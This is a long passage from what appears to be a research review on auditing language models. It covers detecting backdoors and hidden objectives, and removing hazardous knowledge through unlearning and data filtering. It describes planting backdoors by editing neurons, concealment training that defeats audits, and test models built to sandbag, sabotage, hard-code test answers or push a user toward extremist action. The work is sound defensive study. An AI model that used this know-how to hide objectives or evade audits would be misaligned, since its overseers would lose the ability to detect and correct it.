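where h is the residual-stream vector at the last token of prompt x. They also use a version that compares only the vectors' directions. Because the ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the anchor learns to imitate everything about the suspect except the backdoor. Prompts on which the two models still differ a lot are suspicious.

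The test used 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering a different subject or kind of request. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average. None of its prompts expressed the obsession that sets off the payload, but they were close enough in meaning to partly activate whatever recognizes the trigger.

This makes the method promising for triggers that combine several conditions. One backdoor changed the model's political advice only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met just one condition didn't reliably set it off, but several groups of them still scored about three standard deviations above the average. An auditor could therefore discover the two conditions separately, without guessing the combination.

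No other prompts are close in meaning to an arbitrary string, so this advantage disappears. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to locate a purely arbitrary, memorized trigger using a general collection of prompts. On two models where such a trigger disabled refusals, requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks or threats scored highest. An auditor would learn that someone had probably tampered with how the model refuses such requests, but not which string disables the refusals.

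The results also depend on the anchor. When a Llama model was the anchor for a Qwen suspect, the scores of held-out triggers in two backdoors fell from roughly 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. The set of prompts somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

A backdoor may be harder to hide from this method than from the weights statistic. In a test on the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers trained the suspect model with a penalty for differing from the anchor. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor's success rate also fell, from 100% to between 13% and 48%. One backdoor is too little evidence to say whether attackers usually face this trade-off.

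The method can also help search leaked text for triggers. When Haselhorst and colleagues used it to rank their 512 free samples, the question about *Goblet of Fire* came second, between two lines of meaningless numbers. Sampling far more text and ranking it this way might find triggers that don't leak often enough to form recurring strings, though the researchers haven't tried this on a large scale.

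### Neurons with unusual weights

Someone with access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor without training the model on poisoned examples. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that editing fewer than ten neurons is enough. Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent, had discovered the vulnerability in February, and the researchers reported it to security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere before publishing.

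Editing seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model that operates a computer terminal made it run a planted command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none of the test cases without it. An edited 27-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the original on standard tests of mathematics and terminal use, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the change. A scanner that relies on the model having memorized poisoned training text would presumably miss it too, because the model never trained on text containing the trigger.

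The edit does leave evidence in the weights, because it concentrates the whole backdoor in a few neurons. If the original model is available, comparing the two can reveal the edit, since it changes a few neurons a lot, whereas fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model. AI agents also built a detector that works without the original by looking for neurons with unusual weights.

On new checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), the detector flagged 32 of 35 edited ones (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 77% to 98% for the detection rate and 2% to 26% for the false-positive rate. When Zeng and colleagues instead asked Claude Opus 5.5 to audit checkpoints directly, it correctly judged 96 of 103 clean ones to be clean but missed 47 of 114 edited ones.

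### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by AI agents. That is true when about half of the checkpoints are edited, as in the test, but a site that hosts models for download would presumably have far fewer edited ones. Suppose it scans 100,000 checkpoints with the agent-built detector, and one in 1,000 is edited:

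| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,690 | 90,210 | 99,900 |

Only 91 of the 9,781 flags (about 0.9%) are correct, so the site would have to investigate more than 100 flagged checkpoints for every edited one it found. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,300 clean checkpoints without a single false alarm.

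The detector is still useful as a first filter. A flag raises the probability that a checkpoint is edited from 0.1% to 0.9%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.01%. The site could then compare the flagged checkpoints with their publishers' originals, which should settle most cases quickly. For models without a public original, every flag would need a slower investigation.

The scanner for leaked triggers has the same problem, and its tests provide even less evidence of how serious it is. If one model in 1,000 is backdoored and the scanner detects backdoored models at a rate of 36 in 41, about 8% of flags would be correct at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 0.4% at 20%. Testing thirteen clean models isn't enough to distinguish these two cases. Adding the eight that Sun and colleagues tested only lowers the upper limit on the false-positive rate from about 20% to 13%.

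False alarms are easier to rule out when a method names a trigger, because an auditor can test it. Khilar's statistic returns only one token, so the auditor may have to guess the rest of the phrase, but that search is far smaller than starting from nothing. A flag on unusual neurons is harder to check because the auditor still doesn't know which input activates them.

### Entries learned in pretraining

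The backdoors in all these tests came from fine-tuning or direct editing. An association learned in ordinary pretraining, among trillions of other tokens, might not leave any of the same traces.

A trigger leaks when it appears often relative to the rest of the training data. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to backdoor a 13-billion-parameter model made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. If the model's free samples reflected its training text in proportion, and all documents were about the same length, 510 samples would have roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of including any poisoned document. An auditor would need about 1.9 million samples for a 95% chance, and the trigger might still appear in only one of them, so it wouldn't show up as a recurring string.

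The true odds could be better, because models memorize repeated text disproportionately well and the 250 documents all share a trigger. But the scanner prompts the model with chat markers, which appear mostly in fine-tuning data, so its samples would lean towards that data.

Comparing a model with its base fails for a simpler reason. If the backdoor was already in the base, it is in both models. Let P be the part of the weights that holds it, and let F₁ and F₂ be the changes made by two different fine-tunes. Then

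(W + P + F₁) − (W + P + F₂) = F₁ − F₂

and the backdoor cancels out. The clean fine-tunes that Khilar's method uses for calibration would contain the backdoor as well. The auditor would need an independent model that doesn't contain it. Haselhorst and colleagues' method allows this, but its signal was much weaker with an anchor from another family, and it still needs prompts close to the trigger.

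Searching for unusual neurons seems no more promising. The edited neurons stand out because someone put the whole backdoor into a few of them, and pretraining need not do that. Even if it did, a neuron that responds to one rare input isn't suspicious in itself, since Qwen2.5-7B has neurons for Barack Obama and Paris. A detector sensitive enough to find a trigger's neuron might also flag the neurons for thousands of harmless people and places.

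The Gaperon models, whose triggers date from pretraining, would be a natural place to test all of this.

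## Whether a goal can be stored as an association

A backdoor with a fixed reply links one trigger to one output, but a hidden objective produces different outputs in different situations. For example, a model that secretly favours one company might slant a comparison of suppliers, leave a loophole in a contract, or change the subject when a user grows suspicious. These actions have little in common except that they benefit the same company.

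An objective like this has three parts:

- the condition under which it applies, such as a conversation about purchasing
- its content, meaning whom or what it serves
- the machinery that works out which action serves it in each new situation

A goal's condition and content can both be stored as small associations. Picking one condition out of 100,000 features takes about 17 bits, and picking one beneficiary out of the 6.1 million entities in the GPT-4.1 crawl takes about 23. A working objective would need more than these 40 bits combined, because the link between condition and beneficiary has to hold in many contexts. It could still use only a tiny fraction of the 16 billion bits that a model with 8 billion parameters can hold.

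### Why the machinery can't be a table

A table could replace the machinery that pursues a goal only by listing the right action for every situation. If an agent observes one of 10 possible things at each step, and the best action depends on everything it has observed so far, the table needs a separate entry for each of the 10¹² possible histories after 12 steps.

If each entry only has to pick one of 10 actions, it takes log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, so the table takes 3.3 trillion bits, about 200 times what the 8-billion-parameter model can hold. The model could hold a table for at most 9 steps, and a model ten times the size could hold one for only 10. A language model would also face far more than ten possible observations per step, because its users can type almost anything.

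Learning the table would be just as hard. If the entries follow no rule, the training data has to include every one of them, which means at least a trillion examples.

The count applies only when different histories call for different actions. An agent that always carries out the same 12 actions needs a single table entry, and one that reacts only to its latest observation needs 10. Some harmful behaviour is this simple. An agent might also act on a summary of the history, such as whether the user seems suspicious. Its table would then be short, but it would also need machinery to compute the summary.

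This style of argument comes from a debate about a thought experiment in Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block, a philosopher, imagined a machine that holds an hour-long conversation purely by lookup. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. At each turn, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with what both sides have typed so far, picks one at random, and types its next sentence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this process to a lookup in a hash table.

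Block wanted to show that a machine could behave intelligently while having "the intelligence of a toaster". One objection was that the table would be too large. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the argument only needed such a machine to be logically possible. The objection still matters to auditors, because they examine real models, which have a limited number of parameters.

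A table also has no output for an input that isn't in it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, so it can't give the product of 13 × 12. A hidden objective stored this way would fail in any situation its designer hadn't foreseen.

Block also mentioned a hybrid that combines a small number of stored conversations with a set of general tricks. Auditors have more reason to worry about a hybrid like this than about a pure lookup table.

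### Redirecting machinery that is already there

A language model already has general machinery for planning, persuading and following instructions. We can write it as a function P:

action = P(goal, history)

Normally the user's request supplies the goal, but a stored association could add another. When the association's condition is met, it would add a vector for a goal such as "favour this company" to the residual stream, and P would treat that vector much as it treats an instruction. The trillion-entry table would then be unnecessary, because P would work out the action in each new situation. An auditor who studied P would find nothing unusual, because P is the same in a clean model.

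The way researchers build test models shows that redirecting P takes little text. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) needed sample conversations in which an assistant shows some hidden behaviour. They described the behaviour in a prompt to a version of Claude trained only to be helpful, and it acted the behaviour out over several turns. The model supplied everything except the condition and the content, which came from the prompt. It remains to be shown that an entry in the weights can have the same effect as a prompt.

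Developers deliberately train models to have standing goals, such as being helpful and refusing dangerous requests. An auditor who traced where P's goals come from should therefore expect to find some that nobody in the conversation supplied. To know whether one of these stored goals was harmful, the auditor would have to read its content, which an algorithm-level audit takes as given.

### A model that learned what reward models like

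The best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden objective is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They gave four teams a model that secretly tried to please reward models, which are the models that score outputs during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original model was made and repeat the process with Llama 3.3 70B. It has three stages:

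1. Knowledge. The model trains on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and like to see a country's population in brackets after its name.
2. Objective. The model trains to exploit these biases in its answers. The original used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the replication used pairs of answers that exploited more and fewer biases. Both left five biases out of this stage.
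3. Concealment. The model trains to resist questions designed to make it reveal what it is doing.

The five biases left out of the second stage matter most here. One was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. The model had read about this bias but never practised exploiting it. In the replication, the second stage made the model exploit both the trained biases and the five untrained ones more often.

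Separate links from recipes to chocolate and from countries to populations can't explain this, because they contain nothing about Spanish. The second stage must have taught the model something more general, roughly "do what reward models like", and the model then looked up what they like. The 52 biases are stored associations of the kind an algorithm-level audit would skip, and that objective connects them to behaviour. A version fine-tuned only on high-scoring answers didn't generalize to the untrained biases, so the connection didn't form under every kind of training.

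The replication also found possible evidence of the connection inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the original Llama model, and looked at the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's replies. One was active when the model quoted populations, added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged users to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents about the biases.

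In the original model, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. An auditor who relied on that description would have thought the feature was harmless. Its link to the objective is only a correlation, and the researchers don't know whether finding the feature would have helped a team identify the objective.

### Who found the objective

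Three of the four teams found the original model's objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. The interpretability audit was somewhat easier because its sparse autoencoder had been trained on the synthetic documents.

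The researchers also sampled text from the model in two indirect ways. When it wrote the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases, and when it continued a third-person text about "the assistant", 11.4% did. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after the concealment stage, so how well these methods work depends on details of the training.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. It found the objective in 13% of runs. In many of the other runs, the agent fixed on an early guess. The rate rose to 42% when an outer process pooled the findings of many agents. The interpretability tools and the data search mattered most for winning. The agent may succeed less often on other models, because Anthropic also used this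 game to develop it.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, needed only the outputs of the replicated model and its base. For every possible next token, they calculated

Δ = (score in the fine-tuned model) − (score in the base model)

A typical run uses 1,000 passages of ordinary web text. It records the 100 tokens with the largest Δ at each of the first 30 positions in a passage, then counts which tokens appear most often. The results included "chocolate", several chemical elements and the programming language Kotlin, and pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. Variants of "AI" were among the most frequent tokens, which hints at the theme that connects the biases. Spanish and multilingual passages brought out colour words, so the choice of text affects which entries an auditor can find.

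This is an impressive result for such a simple method, but it recovers the content of the documents rather than the objective. A model trained on documents about the biases would plausibly favour many of the same words even if it never acted on those biases. Like the other comparisons with a base model, the method would also miss an association learned during pretraining.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

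AuditBench covers more than a single game, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, some encourage users to become emotionally attached, and some give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, either with 3,000 sample conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess with one of two methods, which gives four versions of each behaviour.

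The document-trained models are the closest experimental match for redirection. The documents reported fictional evaluations of an assistant called PRISM-4. After training on them, the model showed the behaviour they described when its prompt identified it as PRISM-4, even though the prompt didn't mention the behaviour. The name worked as a key and the described behaviour as its value, and the model could already act on such a description. The later training against confessions did include demonstrations, but the documents had already been enough to produce the behaviour.

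To compare auditing methods, Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's 10 final guesses matched the behaviour.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that starts varied texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| A helper model that sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
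| A helper model that writes varied beginnings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

A successful run can include nine wrong guesses, so these figures are a poor measure of false alarms. Honesty steering did harm partly because the steered models confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

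The training method strongly affected how often a planted behaviour was found. Text completion with a helper model found it in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models. For models trained on demonstrations and then penalized for confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model that has stored a description of its behaviour can apparently repeat it, but when a model has learned from demonstrations, investigators mostly have to observe the behaviour itself.

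This is mildly reassuring, because the more durable kind of backdoor may also be easier to elicit. In the file-path experiments of Hu and colleagues, backdoors described in prose survived later training better than demonstrated ones. But the two studies used very different models and behaviours, and nobody has tested both properties together.

Tools that look inside the model helped only with the easier targets. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. The agent was responsible for some of these failures. For example, in models that cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the problems' input and output formats, but the agent kept asking general coding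 questions.

One result also complicates the earlier explanation of why some triggers don't leak. The model that flatters Anthropic's researchers learned from demonstrations, and its training penalized only errors in the assistant's replies, so it should have learned little about how to write users' messages. Yet when the agent made it write them, it wrote as users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. The replies in the training data may have mentioned the users' employer often enough to reveal the condition, which wouldn't happen with an arbitrary string.

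Concealment seems to greatly affect how well audits work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it, and cleared both harmless ones. Auditors did much worse in a different game that Kocher and colleagues describe, in which two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

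### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger built models with a narrower objective. Each model is loyal to one politician. When a user expresses extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 conversations. Some conversations showed the loyal behaviour, and others showed the model refusing when the condition was absent or the views favoured a different politician.

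All three models showed the behaviour in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the condition and at most 1% of those about another politician. When the researchers left out the refusals, these rates rose to 22% and 19%, although the second is probably nearer 13% because the automatic judge flagged too many cases. The extra activations clustered on politicians from the same part of the political spectrum. We would expect this if similar keys retrieve the same value until training separates them.

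A fixed-phrase backdoor in the same 7-billion-parameter model reached 100% after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty took the full 60,000 to reach 70%. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the payload, but the loyalty's condition was also more complex, so the comparison doesn't show whether the payload or the condition was harder to learn.

They then tested five kinds of questioning that use only the model's outputs, with auditors who knew different amounts:

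| What the auditor knows | Attempts that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition | 0% |
| The politician | 0–17%, depending on the model and method |

The first three rows cover seven models and 3,150 attempts, so a small sample doesn't explain the zeros. Knowing the condition didn't help auditors, but knowing the politician helped a little. When auditors asked the three main models directly about the right politician, 10% to 17% of the answers revealed the loyalty. At 10%, asking 30 times would have about a 96% chance of revealing it. Checking 1,000 public figures this way would take 30,000 questions, which auditors could easily ask. But for three further models trained mostly on ordinary conversation, direct questioning worked in at most 3% of attempts.

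Searching for the politician and the condition together would take about 12 trillion conversations, assuming 20 for each pairing of the 100,000 conditions and 6.1 million beneficiaries used earlier. Shortlists of 100 conditions and 100 beneficiaries would reduce this to 200,000, but the auditor would have to guess the right shortlists. The auditor would also need controls, because untrained models sometimes gave similar answers to extreme prompts. When both the politician and the condition were known, an automated audit of the smallest model recorded loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations, compared with 70% for the version that had never learned any loyalty.

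The training data was more revealing. When 12.5% of it was poisoned, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its highest concern rating to seven of 100 sampled conversations, five of which were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, it gave that rating to three conversations, one of which was poisoned. These numbers are small, though one correct flag may be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger also point to recent work in which models developed backdoors by generalizing from training examples that were each harmless. A search for harmful examples would miss such backdoors.

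This loyalty requires only simple machinery, since the model just has to recognize a situation and respond with encouragement. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a more serious kind, in which a model needs no trigger and schemes for its principal in any situation. They judged that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency for this but might soon have them. If models do gain these abilities, the extra danger would come from better general machinery, and the stored entry wouldn't have to grow.

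### Where the planted objectives sit

In all of these experiments with hidden objectives, the researchers who planted them in open models used LoRA adapters. To each weight matrix W that it modifies, an adapter adds

ΔW = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ

Each term has the form of a stored association, with aᵢ as the key and bᵢ as the value. The number of terms, r, was 16 for the loyal models, 64 for AuditBench's planted behaviours and 256 for each stage of the replicated auditing game. So 16 outer products per matrix are enough to turn a helpful assistant into one with a narrow loyalty. The rest of the model's weights never changed, which supports the idea that a small addition can redirect mechanisms the model already has.

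It doesn't show that the adapter added only a condition and a beneficiary, because even a small adapter adds millions of numbers across a model's layers, which leaves room for some new mechanisms. It also doesn't show that an objective would naturally take this form, because an adapter can make only this kind of change.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, looked for planted objectives by asking what a model represents that other models don't. They first trained a shared sparse autoencoder, the atlas, on the activations of four models from different developers. For a fifth model, they calculated

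r = h − D·z

Here h is the fifth model's activation vector, z is the atlas's sparse code for the four other models reading the same text, and D is a matrix that makes D·z as close to h as possible. The remainder r is the part of h that D·z doesn't capture. A second sparse autoencoder then splits r into features.

Researchers planted three objectives in Mistral and Qwen models with 7 billion parameters: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending the ancient theory of planetary epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their method ranked a feature for the planted objective first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a method that compares two models. Subtracting the six highest-ranked directions while the model wrote its answer reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero for every objective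 in both models.

This is better evidence about location than a correlation would be, because the behaviour depended on what the researchers removed. Removing the directions only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at much greater strength. The models therefore seem to retrieve or rebuild the aim as they write, rather than look it up once and carry it forward, at least at the layer Wu and Che examined.

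The method is less useful for discovering an objective than the perfect ranking suggests. Wu and Che ranked features by comparing transcripts that showed the objective with transcripts that didn't, so they already had prompts that brought it out. An auditor without such prompts would have to search a remainder that is mostly harmless. For the original models, the atlas left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% in Qwen's. On ordinary web text, the second autoencoder found 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen. An objective that all the reference models share would also look normal.

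Researchers chose every objective in these experiments, wrote documents or demonstrations to instil it, and trained the models on them in a short, separate stage. Such narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's representations, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour emerges more diffusely. Ordinary training over a much longer period could spread an objective across many weights, or create mechanisms for it that a clean model lacks. New mechanisms would give an algorithm-level audit more to find than the very little it had with the planted objectives.

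## Whether hazardous knowledge is a set of stored facts

Dangerous technical expertise, like a hidden objective, may not be a list of stored facts. Some of it is individual facts, which a model can store as associations, but it also includes procedures, which require knowing the order of the steps and what to do when one goes wrong. A model can also reason from facts that are harmless on their own to conclusions it has never stored.

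### A recipe with no entry

Suppose a developer wants a model that can't explain how to make fresh cheese, and has deleted every cheese recipe from it. The model has still stored these facts:

- Milk contains a protein called casein.
- Acid makes casein clump together, especially in hot milk.
- Lemon juice is acidic.
- Cloth holds back lumps and lets liquid through.

A model that can reason from these facts will suggest heating milk, stirring in lemon juice and straining the result through a cloth, which is how people make paneer. None of the four entries mentions cheese. An auditor who read the whole lookup table would rightly approve all four, because each is useful in ordinary cooking or chemistry.

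The auditor would have to inspect combinations of entries to find the recipe, and the 100 million triples in the GPT-4.1 crawl can form about 4 × 10³⁰ sets of four. Deleting entries one at a time doesn't help much either. If the fact about lemon juice is deleted, the model can use vinegar. Deleting the fact about casein would prevent both methods, but the model could no longer explain why lemon curdles the milk in a cup of tea.

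A model may have stored a whole procedure, or it may partly work the procedure out by reasoning. If it has memorized a published protocol word for word, there is a stored copy for an auditor to find. It may instead have stored only what each step achieves and work out the order as it writes. The resulting instructions could be identical in both cases.

Even a single hazardous fact is not stored in a way that marks it as dangerous. In a matrix memory, it is an outer product vkᵀ like any other. Unlike a backdoor, which pairs a key with a payload that doesn't belong with it, a hazardous fact is usually a true association. The hazard comes from what someone does with it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccine manufacture, which requires some of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons. The weights contain no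 information about who will ask, what else that person knows, or what they intend.

How much real expertise a model could derive this way is an open question. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data, but it leaves open whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from text that a safety filter has approved. Cheese is an easy case because the chemistry is simple. Many technical facts, such as values that had to be measured in a laboratory, don't follow from anything else a model is likely to have read.

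### What WMDP measures

Researchers usually test for hazardous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice benchmark. Experts wrote its biology questions about dual-use processes and laboratory techniques, choosing facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous ones. A correct answer therefore suggests that a model may have related hazardous knowledge, but doesn't demonstrate that it does.

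A high score shows that a model can pick out many of these facts, but part of the score may come from skill at taking tests. If a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, it scores

score = K + (1 − K)/4

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. By this formula, a model following that rule would appear to know 28% of the answers, although the rule requires no knowledge of biology. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others.

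Another of their experiments shows the same weakness. They trained models on biology text they had deliberately filled with errors, hoping to make the models harder to teach. The models' scores often rose. Since the text was wrong, the researchers suspect it only made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them exploit patterns in the questions.

A low score establishes less than a high one, because it shows only that the model didn't give the correct answers when asked in that way. The test leaves out practical skill, plans that take many steps to work out, and facts that nobody wrote a question about. If the questions were a random sample from a million hazardous facts, and a model knew none of the 1,000 it was asked about, it could still know up to about 3,000 of the million, at 95% confidence. The questions aren't a random sample, so even this limit doesn't hold.

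A low score also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a standard unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) to Qwen3.5. RMU trains a model to scramble its internal vectors when it reads hazardous text. The score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 41.6%. They then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed, and the score rose to 78.8%. The model could hardly have learned the answers from that text, so it must have kept most of the knowledge after RMU.

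### Filtering the training text

Developers can avoid having to search a model for harmful entries by controlling what it stores. O'Brien and colleagues, at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested the simplest way to do this, removing hazardous text before training.

The researchers began with 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats and had a language model extract key terms from them. They then flagged every document in the training data that contained at least two of these terms. The strict version of the filter removed all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore the ones that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion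 parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

The filtered models scored at about chance on the version of WMDP without visible options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the filter's recall at 98% and its precision at 44%, so it caught nearly all the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. Filtering can probably still work despite the missed documents, because a model needs to see a fact many times to store it well. If the filter misses documents at random, a fact that appears in 100 hazardous documents will remain in about two, while one that appears in 10,000 will remain in about 200, which may be enough for the model to learn it. Filtering should therefore work best on obscure facts.

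O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the threat-related documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, although it quickly undid one of the other methods.

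The researchers point out that 10,000 training steps is not much for anyone who can already run 100. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

Filtering gave no protection against attackers who put the information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without its abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text, blocked this attack. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned a model first and then supplied the abstract.

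Filtering the training data therefore keeps certain facts from being stored in the model but doesn't remove its ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage may not need a model to read it. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring about a procedure that someone has to assemble from dozens of papers, because most of the model's help then comes from its skill at combining them.

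According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems durable when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a niche topic or a simple tendency such as toxic language. They cite a test in which filtering didn't work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge depends on a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or willing to help with a crime without knowing anything precise. If they are right, filtering would work better against hazardous knowledge than against a hidden objective.

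### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence in it matters. That sentence can be enough to teach a model something. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned basic French from English documents that contained an occasional French phrase.

Their filter works on individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. To label the training text, they took about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder and marked each token that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that activated any. They then trained a small classifier on these labels. This is an unusual use of features, because it examines a model's training text instead of the finished model.

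The researchers tried two ways of filtering the marked tokens. In the first, the model still reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The second also replaces them in the text with a blank marker. Across models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering worked better as the models grew. With the second method, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

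The filtered models kept most of their knowledge of biology but scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". This is some evidence that models can't easily work out missing knowledge from a related subject. But these models were far weaker at reasoning than current models, which might work out much more from what remains.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level. At the largest size, undoing token blanking took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but the two tests used different subjects, filters and measures of success, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

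The best classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more labelling errors made the filter clearly less effective. Removing more of the text made up for a poor classifier, but the model also lost some other knowledge. Rathi and Radford also point out a problem that better labels wouldn't solve. Their classifier identifies tokens that are about medicine, but the filter needs to remove any token that makes the model better at medicine. Some of those tokens may look unrelated to medicine and pass through the filter, as the facts about lemon juice and cloth would.

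### Confining a subject to chosen weights

Another approach lets the model learn the hazardous subject but controls where it stores it. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a small part of each layer, for example one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 MLP units. They then treat each piece of text according to its label:

| Label | While the model reads the text | When the weights change |
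|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All weights work | Only the reserved weights change |
| Harmless | The reserved weights are set to zero | Only the other weights change |
| None | All weights work | All weights change |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The model was trained on harmless text without them, so it should lose little besides the hazardous knowledge.

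Unlabelled text can change any weight, but in practice unlabelled hazardous text mostly changes the reserved weights, as labelled text does. This is probably because a training step changes a unit's outgoing weights in proportion to the unit's activity, as in a matrix memory. Suppose a reserved unit has learned from labelled text to respond to a subject with an activity of 0.9, while an ordinary unit responds with 0.1. For the same error, an unlabelled text on that subject changes the reserved unit's outgoing weights nine times as much as the ordinary unit's. The better the reserved units predict such text, the less error remains to change the ordinary units' weights.

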